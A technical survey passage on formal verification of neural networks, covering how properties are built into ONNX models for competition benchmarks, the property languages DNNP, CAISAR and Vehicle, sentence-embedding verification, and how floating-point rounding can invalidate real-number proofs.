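DNNV prepares problems for verifiers in nearly the same way. *Property Reduction*, part of DNNV's documentation, describes adding only the final layers and leaving the input constraints in the query. For verifiers that check output ranges instead of classes, the property is that v stays above 0. For example, a classifier with ten kinds of clothing might be required never to score "pullover" below "sneaker" when it recognises a coat. A violation needs "coat" to outscore the nine other classes and "pullover" to score below "sneaker", so DNNV adds ten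 ReLUs, one for each comparison, and a sum.

Others have since built on DNNF. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a tool that builds a network from a dataset and uses DNNF to look for inputs that violate a requirement on the network's output.

### The whole query in one model

DNNF builds one network per case, so the traffic-sign query would need 42, each containing the full classifier. David Shriver's newer verifier, Agate, uses a similar transformation but combines all the cases in a single model, according to his description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce. One way to do this with DNNF's sums would be to take their minimum, which is zero exactly when some case has a counterexample.

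Agate then searches this model for counterexamples with a simple attack and, in parallel, tries to prove the property by using interval arithmetic and splitting the input box. It did poorly in the 2026 competition, partly because a bug in how it processed counterexamples made them invalid. Any tool of this kind has to process counterexamples, because the input it finds may belong to the rewritten problem rather than the original network. In DNNF's version, for example, the tool must convert t = 0.5 back to a distance before running the original network on it.

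Each network in the SAT ReLU benchmark encodes an entire logic formula. Edoardo Manino, who proposed the benchmark, generated 100 random formulas whose answers he knew in advance, half of them satisfiable. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", all of which must be true. For values of 0 and 1, this clause is false only when r = 1 and p = q = 0, which is exactly when ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1. The network outputs 1 minus the sum of one such term per clause, so its output reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

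A verifier could set p = 0.5, which is not a truth value, so a second output has to penalise values between 0 and 1. The expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) does this because it is 0 at both ends and positive in between. This construction needs one neuron per clause and two per variable, which matches the size of Manino's networks. The query always requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0, so the logic formula is encoded only in the weights.

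### What the competition benchmarks moved

Several teams that proposed benchmarks for VNN-COMP also put parts of the property into the model. Two of them said they did this because of VNN-LIB's limits.

LinearizeNN concerns a network that keeps an aircraft on course while it taxis. Its proposers approximated the network with linear formulas, one for each region of the input space, and wanted to check that the network's output stayed within a margin of the formula. The allowed range therefore changes with the input, but a typical VNN-LIB tool takes fixed limits. So they added a skip connection, which carries the inputs directly to the end of the network, and a linear layer that computes the formula there.

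The same change works on the two-neuron network. Its output y never exceeds x0, which one can check in each row of the four-case table. To verify this with fixed limits, we add two nodes to the ONNX model and make v the output:

```
  s = Gemm (x, W3)
  v = Sub (y, s)
```

W3 is a column containing 1 and 0, so s equals x0 and v equals y − x0. The answer to the query "is there an input with v > 0?" is no.

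In ml4acopf, a network predicts how to run an electric grid at a given load. Verifiers must check whether its predictions come close enough to satisfying the physical constraints, including the balance of power at each point of the grid and the limits of each line. These constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB doesn't have, so the proposers added a second component to the model that computes how badly each constraint is violated. The query then limits the size of the violations. The prediction network uses only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, so a verifier has to handle trigonometric functions only because of the property. The second component would still be needed with VNN-LIB 2.0, whose grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine.

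The cersyve benchmark covers safety certificates, networks that mark out a set of safe states for a controlled system. A valid certificate must exclude all forbidden states, and a system that starts in the safe set must never leave it. Checking a certificate also requires knowing what the controller does in each state and where the system goes next. The proposers therefore built the controller, the system's dynamics and the constraints into each model, leaving only a box of input states and two inequalities on the output to specify.

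The α,β-CROWN team proposed LSNC-ReLU, another control benchmark. They trained a small ReLU network to imitate the nonlinear equations for a quadrotor drone, and put that network in the model in place of the equations. Verifiers that support only ReLUs can therefore handle the benchmark. A proof covers the imitation, and it applies to the drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

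Two benchmarks use an image generator to describe the set of inputs. The distribution-shift benchmark tests whether a digit classifier still recognises a digit after a shear, which slants the image. A shear moves many pixels together, so a box that bounds each pixel separately would also contain many images that are not slanted digits. The Marabou team therefore placed a generator in front of the classifier. The generator takes the original image and a few numbers that describe the distortion, and the query bounds those numbers. The model has 792 inputs, of which 784 would be the pixels of a 28 × 28 image, leaving eight for the distortion. The proof covers the slanted images that the generator can produce, which may not include every one a camera would capture.

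cGAN tests the generator itself. The generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The joined model has only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the scene, although the image passed between the networks has up to 64 × 64 pixels. The verifier must determine whether the estimate can differ too much from the requested distance. The property still holds if both networks make the same mistake about distance.

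NN4Sys includes networks that help a database find records. The original design is a tree, in which one network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle this selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the whole job. The other benchmarks add something to a network or join several together, but this one replaces the original networks, so a proof about the replacement may not hold for the tree.

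### Monotonicity as a merged network

NN4Sys also includes monotonicity properties, which require a larger input to give a larger output. Like the house-price property, they compare two runs of the same network, so a VNN-LIB 1.0 query requires a single model that contains both runs.

Take the two-neuron network, f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x0 + x1 − 1), and the property that raising x0 never lowers the output. We need a model with three inputs, x0, x1 and an increase d, whose output is

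f(x0 + d, x1) − f(x0, x1)

The query is whether this can be negative. The obvious input box lets each of the three inputs range from 0 to 1. For this network the answer is no, which is correct because neither ReLU's output can decrease when x0 increases.

The box is still wrong, because it allows x0 = 1 and d = 1. The second run then uses x0 + d = 2, which is outside the range the property was about. Suppose the network had a third neuron, ReLU(x0 − 1), and subtracted three times its value from the output. When x0 is between 0 and 1, this neuron is zero, so the network would behave as before. But its output at (2, 0) would be 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, compared with 1 at (1, 0). A verifier would return x0 = 1, x1 = 0, d = 1 as a counterexample, and the network would appear to fail a property that it satisfies. A trained network could easily contain something like this, because training doesn't control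 what happens outside the range of the data.

We need the additional condition x0 + d ≤ 1. VNN-LIB 1.0 can express it, but a verifier that accepts only boxes cannot use it. The usual solution is to make x0 + d a second output and limit that instead. Here is the complete model for the original two-neuron network:

```
<ir_version: 8, opset_import: ["" : 13]>
monotone (float[1,3] x) => (float[1,2] y)
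<
  float[5,3] W1 = {1.0, -1.0, 0.0,
                   1.0,  1.0, 0.0,
                   1.0, -1.0, 1.0,
                   1.0,  1.0, 1.0,
                   1.0,  0.0, 1.0},
  float[5] b1 = {0.0, -1.0, 0.0, -1.0, 0.0},
  float[5,2] W2 = {-1.0, 0.0,
                   -1.0, 0.0,
                    1.0, 0.0,
                    1.0, 0.0,
                    0.0, 1.0}
>
{
  z = Gemm <transB = 1> (x, W1, b1)
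  h = Relu (z)
  y = Gemm (h, W2)
}
```

Neurons h1 and h2 belong to the run with x0, and h3 and h4 to the run with x0 + d. The last neuron carries x0 + d to the output, and its ReLU changes nothing because the sum is never negative. In the query, after the declarations and the bounds on the three inputs, come two lines:

```
(assert (< Y_0 0.0))
(assert (<= Y_1 1.0))
```

With the troublesome neuron added to both runs, the false counterexample would now have Y_1 = 2, so the query would exclude it.

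The query also needs the strict "<". If a tool supports only "<=", the query is satisfiable for every network, because d = 0 makes the two runs identical and their difference 0. The user can ask for Y_0 ≤ −0.001 instead, but an unsat answer then does not rule out decreases smaller than 0.001.

Using both values of x0 as inputs, instead of x0 and d, would still require the extra output. The box would then be right, but the query would have to require one value to be at least as large as the other, which a box can't express either.

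### What a merged model costs

The main argument for building properties into models is that existing verifiers can then check them without a new standard or added support for domains such as power grids. SobolBox reads only VNN-LIB 1.0, yet Ladner and colleagues list it as a participant in LinearizeNN, ml4acopf, cersyve, cGAN and the distribution-shift benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, nnenum also took part in LinearizeNN, cGAN and NN4Sys that year.

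Roy and colleagues call the practice unsatisfactory for two reasons, one of which is that a solver can't share bounds between copies of the same network. In the monotonicity model, x0 − x1 lies between −1 and 1, and so does x0 + d − x1, because x0 + d is also at most 1. But a verifier given only the merged model and its input box calculates a range from −1 to 2 for x0 + d − x1.

The verifier also has no record that h1 and h3 are the same neuron in two runs. With that information, the proof is short. The input to h3 is the input to h1 plus d, and a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so h3 is at least h1. Likewise, h4 is at least h2, so the difference can't be negative. Without that information, the linear relaxation that mixed-integer solvers start from allows h1 = h2 = 0.5 and h3 = h4 = 0 at x0 = x1 = 0.5 and d = 0. This gives a lower bound of −1 for a difference that is actually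 0, and the solver has to split on h1 and h2 to close the gap. The four resulting cases are easy to check, but a network with 300 ReLUs would have 600 after merging.

The other objection is that the ONNX file being verified is not the one people deploy. How much this matters depends on what was changed. LinearizeNN adds its new layers after the original ones, so a program could remove them and compare the rest with the deployed file, node by node. In the monotonicity model above, the same matrices hold the weights of both runs, so a program would have to separate the weights before checking them. The networks that NN4Sys trained as substitutes cannot be compared with the deployed ones in this way.

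Mistakes in the added layers are probably harder to notice than mistakes in a query. Suppose someone writes the minimum as a − ReLU(b − a), with the subtraction the wrong way round. For a = 1 and b = 3 the result is −1, although both numbers are positive, so a verifier could return unsat while a real counterexample exists. For a = 2 and b = −1 the result is 2, which would produce a false violation. The competition would accept that violation because its check runs the merged model, which contains the mistake. Running the original network on the same input and evaluating the property separately would expose the error. An unsat answer provides no input to run, so someone has to inspect the added layers, and the query no longer shows what those layers were supposed to compute.

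## Languages for writing properties above the verifier's input, 2021 to 2026

A script writes the 5,400 pixel bounds of a traffic-sign query, and the resulting VNN-LIB file does not show how the script numbered the pixels, normalised the limits or negated the property.

A property language lets people write a property as a formula, which a compiler then translates into the verifier's input. Ordinary software verification already works this way, with languages such as Dafny that compile to SMT-LIB. The main attempts to do the same for neural networks are DNNP, CAISAR and Vehicle.

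We can compare these languages on a classifier with three classes and two inputs between 0 and 1. Its dataset has two points, (0.5, 0.25) in class 0 and (1, 0.5) in class 2. We want the class to stay the same when each input changes by up to 0.125.

### DNNP

DNNP is the property language of DNNV, the program that prepares ONNX networks for 13 verifiers. A DNNP property is a Python file that ends in a logical formula:

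```
from dnnv.properties import *
import numpy as np

N = Network("N")
points = np.load("points.npy")
i = Parameter("index", type=int)
e = Parameter("epsilon", type=float)
x = points[i][None, :]

Forall(x_, Implies(
    And(0 <= x_ <= 1, x - e < x_ < x + e),
    argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x))))
```

`Network("N")` stands for the ONNX file that the user gives DNNV. The user sets the two parameters on the command line, so each run checks one data point. `x_` stands for any input, and `[None, :]` adds the batch dimension.

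Because the file is Python, it can load and prepare the data with the code used for training. Shriver and colleagues do this for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. They subtract 0.286 from each pixel and divide by 0.353, as the network expects, and also divide ε by 0.353. If they had not divided ε, a proof would have covered changes only about a third as large as intended.

The formula compares the network's predicted class near x with its predicted class at x, so a network that consistently misclassifies a coat as a pullover would pass. Comparing with the dataset's correct label instead would make the property stricter.

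Before it runs a verifier, DNNV checks whether that verifier supports the network and the property. In an unfinished draft of their paper, Shriver and colleagues report testing 10 robustness properties on 12 networks. DNNV rejected all 120 combinations for MIPVerify, which assumes inputs lie between 0 and 1, because the properties allowed values outside that range.

DNNP seems to offer less protection against mistakes in the formula. The same draft includes an ACAS Xu property that introduces the variable `_x` but then applies the network to `x_`. DNNP does not require people to declare such variables, so mistakes like this are easy to miss.

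### CAISAR and Vehicle

CAISAR uses WhyML, the typed specification language of the Why3 system. *CAISAR* (2022) gives as one reason for this choice that WhyML doesn't restrict the form of the precondition or postcondition. After some import lines and the permitted ranges for inputs and labels, our property looks like this:

```
goal robustness:
  let nn = read_model "classify.onnx" in
  let data = read_dataset "points.csv" in
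  let eps = (0.125:t) in
  CSV.forall_ data (fun l e ->
    forall x. has_length x (length e) ->
      FeatureVector.valid feature_bounds x ->
      bounded_by_epsilon (x - e) eps ->
      forall j. Label.valid label_bounds j -> j <> l ->
        (nn @@ x)[l] .> (nn @@ x)[j])
```

`goal` introduces the property. Each line of the data file contains a label and then the inputs, so the first point, `0,0.5,0.25`, has label 0 and inputs 0.5 and 0.25. `CSV.forall_` goes through the lines, with `l` as the label and `e` as the inputs. The symbol `@@` applies the network to a vector, and the dot in `.>` marks a floating-point comparison.

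Vehicle is a functional language, in which people build a property from small named functions:

```
type Point = Tensor Rat [2]
type Label = Index 3

@network
classify : Point -> Tensor Rat [3]

@parameter
epsilon : Rat

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
points : Tensor Point [n]

@dataset
labels : Tensor Label [n]

small : Point -> Bool
small p = forall i . -epsilon <= p ! i <= epsilon

valid : Point -> Bool
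valid x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

advises : Point -> Label -> Bool
advises x l = forall j .
  j != l => classify x ! l > classify x ! j

@property
robust : Tensor Bool [n]
robust = foreach i . forall p .
  small p and valid (points ! i + p) =>
    advises (points ! i + p) (labels ! i)
```

Lines beginning with `@` mark external inputs and what Vehicle should prove. The specification gives only the types of the network and datasets, and the user supplies the files when compiling. Vehicle infers `n`, the number of points, from the data. The `!` operator selects an entry of a tensor.

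The two versions state the same property, but Vehicle's types contain more information. A `Point` has exactly two entries and a `Label` can only be 0, 1 or 2, so the type checker rejects a three-entry point or a fourth class before any verifier runs. WhyML's types distinguish a vector from a number but don't record the vector's length, so the user has to state the length in the formula with `has_length`. According to the changelog of CAISAR (2024), version 2.0 prompts the user for this condition if it is missing.

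Types that include tensor sizes can catch mistakes in a specification. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) contains a specification for a car's controller in which the function `safeOutput` takes a tensor with one entry, but the rest of the specification passes it a tensor with two. Vehicle's type checker should reject the listing as printed, while a language without sizes in its types would probably accept it.

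The CAISAR goal is a single statement about the whole dataset, so it is false if even one point is not robust. Vehicle's `robust` is a list of truth values, one per point. CAISAR can use more verifiers. *The CAISAR Platform* reports nine, while the only connection described for Vehicle is to Marabou.

No type checker can determine whether a tie should count as robust. The property above rules ties out, while a similar example in *The CAISAR Platform* uses "≥" and allows them.

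### From one property to four queries

Unlike SMT-LIB, which lets a compiler declare any number of variables, VNN-LIB allows variables only for the network's inputs and outputs. Our Vehicle property therefore cannot keep its variable `p`, the change to the point. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how Vehicle removes such variables. For the point (0.5, 0.25) in class 0, the compilation goes roughly as follows.

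The compiler expands the definitions by inserting the data and writing out each `forall` over positions or classes as a list of cases. The property is then that, for all p0 and p1 between −0.125 and 0.125, if 0.5 + p0 and 0.25 + p1 both lie between 0 and 1, class 0 scores higher than class 1 and class 2.

Negating the statement changes "for all p" to "there is a p". The conditions on p stay the same, and the conclusion becomes "class 1 or class 2 scores at least as high as class 0".

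The compiler introduces variables for the network by replacing each use of `classify` with an output y and recording that its input x equals (0.5 + p0, 0.25 + p1). The two comparisons use `classify` four times, which would give the verifier four copies of the network. Because all four have the same input, the compiler keeps only one.

The recorded equation gives p0 = x0 − 0.5 and p1 = x1 − 0.25. Substituting these into the limits on p removes p and gives 0.375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.625 and 0.125 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.375.

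**Split the "or".** A verifier that supports disjunction can take both alternatives in one query. Marabou needs two. Without its declarations, the first is:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.375))
(assert (<= X_0 0.625))
(assert (>= X_1 0.125))
(assert (<= X_1 0.375))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The second query replaces the last line with `(assert (>= Y_2 Y_0))`. If both queries are unsat, the first entry of `robust` is true. If the verifier finds a counterexample at (0.4, 0.3), Vehicle converts it back to the user's variable, the change p = (−0.1, 0.05).

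The point (1, 0.5) gives two more queries, so the dataset produces four. For this point, the limit on p would allow x0 to reach 1.125, but `valid` caps it at 1.

Removing an image's variables one pixel at a time would be slow, because the number of steps in standard elimination can grow with the cube of the number of variables, reaching about 480 million for a 28 × 28 image. The compiler avoids this by solving for whole tensors where it can, so that x = image + p becomes p = x − image in one step. In Daggitt and colleagues' tests with 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time for robustness and monotonicity properties grew linearly with the number of inputs. When they forced the compiler to work entry by entry, compiling robustness properties quickly became impractical. All ten ACAS Xu properties compiled into 42 queries in about half a second.

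### Properties that do not compile

The small network from the earlier sections has the property that for every x0 there is an x1 with y ≥ x0, because x1 = 0 always works. The negation is that there is an x0 for which y < x0 for every x1. A query cannot express "for every x1", so a verifier could only look for a pair (x0, x1) with y < x0. It might return (0.5, 0.5), where y is 0, but this does not disprove the property, because y is 0.5 when x0 = 0.5 and x1 = 0.

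Vehicle therefore rejects properties that nest "for all" and "there exists" in this way, and CAISAR doesn't support them directly either. The two may still appear side by side. For example, Vehicle compiles "Every input in A is safe, and some input in B triggers the alarm" into separate queries and combines the answers.

Vehicle also has to recover the user's variables from the network's input. Using a solver for linear equations, it can undo normalisation but not squaring. CAISAR needs to know the length of every vector in advance, and it leaves out if-then-else when it moves parts of a property into the network, because few verifiers support ONNX's `If` operator.

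When a compiler can't support a property, the most useful thing it can do is explain why. Some Vehicle specifications run to more than 300 lines, and the clash between quantifiers may come from a function defined far from the property. Vehicle reruns its type checker with rules that track quantifiers and nonlinear arithmetic, then uses the result to show the user where the problem arises.

According to Daggitt and colleagues, DNNV and CAISAR allow only one use of one network per property. This is out of date for CAISAR, which has been able to merge several networks into one ONNX model since version 2.0 in June 2024. *The CAISAR Platform* tests whether two networks agree to within 0.125, but every verifier times out.

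### The embedding gap

People state properties about aircraft, images or sentences, while a verifier works with vectors. An embedding function e turns the real-world input into a vector for the network f, and an unembedding function u turns the network's output into a result. The complete component is

u ∘ f ∘ e

which means applying e, then f, then u. For ACAS Xu, e includes the normalisation that turns 1,500 feet into −0.30353. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about f with a proof about the system around it.

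CAISAR can close part of this gap by adding the normalisation to the network, so users can write the ACAS Xu properties in feet. The added normalisation made verification much harder in tests with one network per property. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten properties in normalised form but only two in physical units, and timed out on the others. Marabou's Python version reported counterexamples to three properties that have none. Vehicle instead removes the normalisation algebraically, as it removed p above, so only the numbers in the query change and the verifier receives the original network.

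Vehicle can also pass the result on to a proof about a larger system. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a car that must stay on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. At each step a network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line and returns a change c in its sideways velocity. Each reading may be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, and the wind may change by up to 1 unit per step. The property for the controller is that, if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

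−1.25 < c + 2·current − previous < 1.25.

The limit of 1.25 leaves just enough room for the errors. In the model, the car's next position is twice its current position, minus its previous position, plus c and the change in the wind. Using readings in place of positions introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same argument applies to the next step.

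Three proofs combine to show that the car is safe:

- Marabou proves a property of f in terms of vectors.
- Vehicle's compilation guarantees that any network with that property also satisfies the condition in metres once e and u are added.
- A proof in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, shows that any controller satisfying the condition keeps the car on the road.

In this example u changes nothing, and e maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The current reading is 8·x0 − 4 and the previous one is 8·x1 − 4, so the two violations become y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≤ 2.75 and y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≥ 5.25. Each violation is a separate query.

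Agda relies on Marabou's verdicts without checking them. Vehicle saves the verdicts with a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Agda calls Vehicle to check that the saved result is still valid, then accepts the property as proved. If someone retrains the network, the Agda proof fails until they verify the new network. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that Vehicle's translation into queries is correct, but they have not proved this for its export to Agda. They describe the car example as a toy scenario, chosen to fit in the paper.

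### Sentences inside boxes

The car's embedding is easy to reverse because every number between 0 and 1 corresponds to a position. This isn't true of a yes/no input, such as Cordeiro and colleagues' example in which "yes" is encoded as 0 and "no" as 1. Verifiers usually receive the whole range from 0 to 1, because listing separate values takes a lot of computation. A proof for the whole range covers both answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to neither.

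Properties of sentences are much harder to write down. Ladner and colleagues list safeNLP among the benchmarks of the 2026 competition. Each of its 1,080 instances is about a box in a 30-dimensional space of sentence embeddings. The method comes from *NLP Verification* by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024). They want a chatbot to recognise when a user asks for medical advice or asks whether it is human, a question the law may require it to answer truthfully.

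One method for text classifiers starts with a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generates variations. Simple rules introduce typing errors ("Are you a robt?") or change the words, and language models write paraphrases. An embedding network turns each version into a vector, and the smallest box around the vectors becomes the input set. For the two-dimensional vectors (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), the box would run from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives every vector in the box the same class.

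If verification succeeds, the classifier will recognise any sentence whose embedding falls in the box, including sentences nobody has written yet. Anyone can compute a sentence's embedding and compare each number with the box's bounds to check whether the sentence is covered.

The proof does not establish how many sentences the box contains. A 30-dimensional box has more than a billion corners, and Casadio and colleagues say that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to sentences. A new phrasing of the question may also fall outside every box.

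A verified box can also contain sentences that belong to a different class. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence is inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

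Casadio and colleagues reply that researchers should measure these problems and report them alongside the share of boxes they verify. They propose two measures. The first is how well verified regions capture new variations of the sentences, and the second, the embedding error, covers sentences that end up in a region whose meaning they don't share. They also recommend checking paraphrases with human readers and automatic similarity scores before building the boxes.

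The experiments suggest that boxes built from paraphrases work better than cubes around single sentences. Small cubes are easy to verify but capture few other sentences, and larger cubes capture more but are harder to verify. The paraphrase boxes did better on both counts, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training the classifier against attacks inside these boxes made more of them verifiable.

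This is a reasonable reply, but the measures are statistics about generated sentences, and real users may write differently. The measures can show that a proof is more relevant, but they don't make it a guarantee about a question's meaning. The Vehicle paper describes a similar limit. Its method does not easily apply to language or vision because nobody has a clear definition of correct behaviour there.

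### From English to a formal property

Language models could also write the properties themselves, so that an engineer would only have to describe a requirement in English. Researchers have mostly tested this on ordinary programs. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, cite benchmark results that depend heavily on the size of the task:

| Task | Correct syntax | Passed verification |
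|---|---|---|
| Single functions | over 99% | over 58% |
| Programs with several functions | 95.67% | 3.69% |

Even the strongest model reached only about 7% on the larger programs when it had eight attempts at each.

A specification can pass verification and still not express what the user wanted. For the small network, "y never exceeds 2" is true and easy to prove, but it is weaker than the requirement that y never exceed 1. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) sorts specifications for C programs into correct, wrong, weak and misled. It also tests whether language models still follow the written requirement when the code they see contains a mistake.

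*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) presents SpecVerify, which turns requirements in English into properties that a software verifier can check. Its experiments used models that have since been surpassed, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its results may understate what is now possible. Li and Song instead leave the specification in English and ask a language model to do the verification as well. This avoids the translation but provides no mathematical proof.

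One way to test a translation is to compare it with a specification known to be right. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a benchmark, CLEVER, that requires a proof that the two are equivalent. The same test could work for network properties, often without the network. For example, ACAS Xu property 3 requires at least one other advisory to score lower than "clear of conflict", but a model might translate it as requiring every other advisory to score lower. Both versions pass a type checker. A solver that compares the formulas could show that they differ by returning the scores 2, 1, 3, 3 and 3, with "clear of conflict" first, which satisfy the requirement but not the translation.

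## Real-number proofs about floating-point networks, 2020 to 2026

CAISAR lets users write floating-point comparisons in a property, but most verifiers it sends the query to still treat the network as a function on the real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, usually with 32-bit numbers, and rounds the result of almost every addition and multiplication. A verifier can therefore prove a property that the deployed network violates.

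### One file with two behaviours

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but just above that only even numbers fit, so the next one is 16,777,218. Now take a network that adds 16,777,216 to its input and subtracts it again:

```
<ir_version: 8, opset_import: ["" : 13]>
absorb (float[1,1] x) => (float[1,1] y)
<
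  float[1] c = {16777216.0}
>
{
  s = Add (x, c)
  y = Sub (s, c)
}
```

The property is that y ≥ 0.5 for every x between 0.9 and 1. Over the real numbers y = x, so the property holds and the query "y < 0.5" is unsat.

When the network runs, the exact sum lies between 16,777,216.9 and 16,777,217, and the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Anything below 16,777,217 is closer to 16,777,216 than to 16,777,218, and the usual rule for ties rounds 16,777,217 itself to 16,777,216. The subtraction then gives y = 0, so every input in the box violates the property.

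The same file can also behave as proved. Software that runs networks often simplifies the graph first, and if it merges the two constants, they cancel and y = x again. Running the network with 64-bit numbers also gives y = x, apart from a tiny error. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that ONNX does not necessarily fix the order of arithmetic operations, so the file alone doesn't determine which behaviour is correct.

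Training is unlikely to produce such a large constant, and most rounding errors are much smaller. Even small errors can break a property that has no margin for error. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A correct proof that the formula is monotonic therefore doesn't apply to the 32-bit program.

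### Verified images that the software misclassified

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether rounding could invalidate proofs about trained networks. They trained two small classifiers to resist attacks, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The proofs came from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They ran the networks with five of PyTorch's methods for computing a convolution, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics card, all of which give the same result over the real numbers.

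On most images the correct class probably wins by far more than any rounding error. Jia and Rinard therefore changed the brightness of each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched the allowed region around it for an image that the running network put in a different class. They used 32 images from each dataset, which made 320 cases, and succeeded in 82:

| How PyTorch computes the convolution | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
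|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 failures. Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often ordinary robustness proofs fail. The result matters most where an attacker can choose the inputs.

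False proofs were harder to obtain this way from CROWN, a less precise verifier that only computes bounds. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the altered ones, so the slack in its bounds worked as a safety margin. But nobody designed that margin to cover rounding, and Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's proof was false on all five implementations. They exploited verifiers' common practice of merging layers whose ReLUs are always active. Like DNNV's removal of batch normalisation, this merging is exact over the real numbers but changes which intermediate results get rounded.

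Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify rounding errors. The network with the two constants is an extreme case. Over the real numbers, its property holds even if x ranges from 0.6 to 1.3, but when run in floating point, the network returns 0 for every x between 0.9 and 1.

### Bounds that allow for rounding

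Interval arithmetic can account for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 16,777,216 then ranges from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, and y ranges from 0 to 2. The range for y contains both the real-number result and the one the program computes. With these bounds, a verifier can't prove y ≥ 0.5 and returns "unknown", which is the right result if nobody has specified how the network will run.

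DeepZ and DeepPoly, two of the verifiers in the ERAN toolkit, allow for rounding in this way. The method covers the deployed network only if the verifier performs the operations in the same order and at the same precision as that network. If the verifier merges the two constants first, it calculates a range of 0.9 to 1 for y, widened by a tiny rounding margin, and reports the property as proved.

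In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that outward rounding gives practical soundness when the network always performs its additions in one known order and the verifier copies that order. Otherwise, the bounds miss a possible result for some sums. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs, so there may be no single order to copy. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

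To test existing verifiers, they modified a digit classifier so that its answers depended on how it ran. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another version, run in PyTorch on a graphics card, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten. They ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. All ten detected the easiest of the three order-dependent behaviours, but none detected the hardest one or the behaviour that depended on precision.

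The hardest test is debatable, because the hidden behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, since it is very hard to list every order of operations a complex system might use. This standard makes sense for someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. It is less pressing for engineers who train their own network and measure the differences, as Valot and colleagues did on the helicopter processor, finding them well within the requirements.

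Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect one would need strong assumptions about the deployment. Jia and Rinard similarly want verifiers to specify which implementations their results apply to. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would have to use it too, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it. More recent work includes *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), on proofs based on how quickly a network's output can change.

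### Networks that leave no room for rounding errors

Another approach changes the network so that rounding no longer affects the result. The weights and intermediate values of a quantised network lie on a coarse grid. Suppose all values are multiples of 1/4 and all weights are multiples of 1/8. Every product, and every sum of products, is then a multiple of 1/32. If the software's error is always below 1/64, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/32 gives the exact result, whatever the order of the additions. Jia and Rinard state the general condition that the product of the two grid steps must be more than twice the largest possible error.

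The network with the two constants could not meet this condition with a fine grid. Near 16,777,216 a single rounding can be off by 1, so the product of the steps would have to be greater than 2.

Binarised networks, such as the traffic-sign classifiers from the 2023 competition, limit most weights to +1 and −1. Sums of these values are whole numbers, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents exactly up to 16,777,216. Jia and Rinard therefore describe verification of binarised networks as both sound and complete. Many such networks also keep some real-valued layers, which must still be handled separately.

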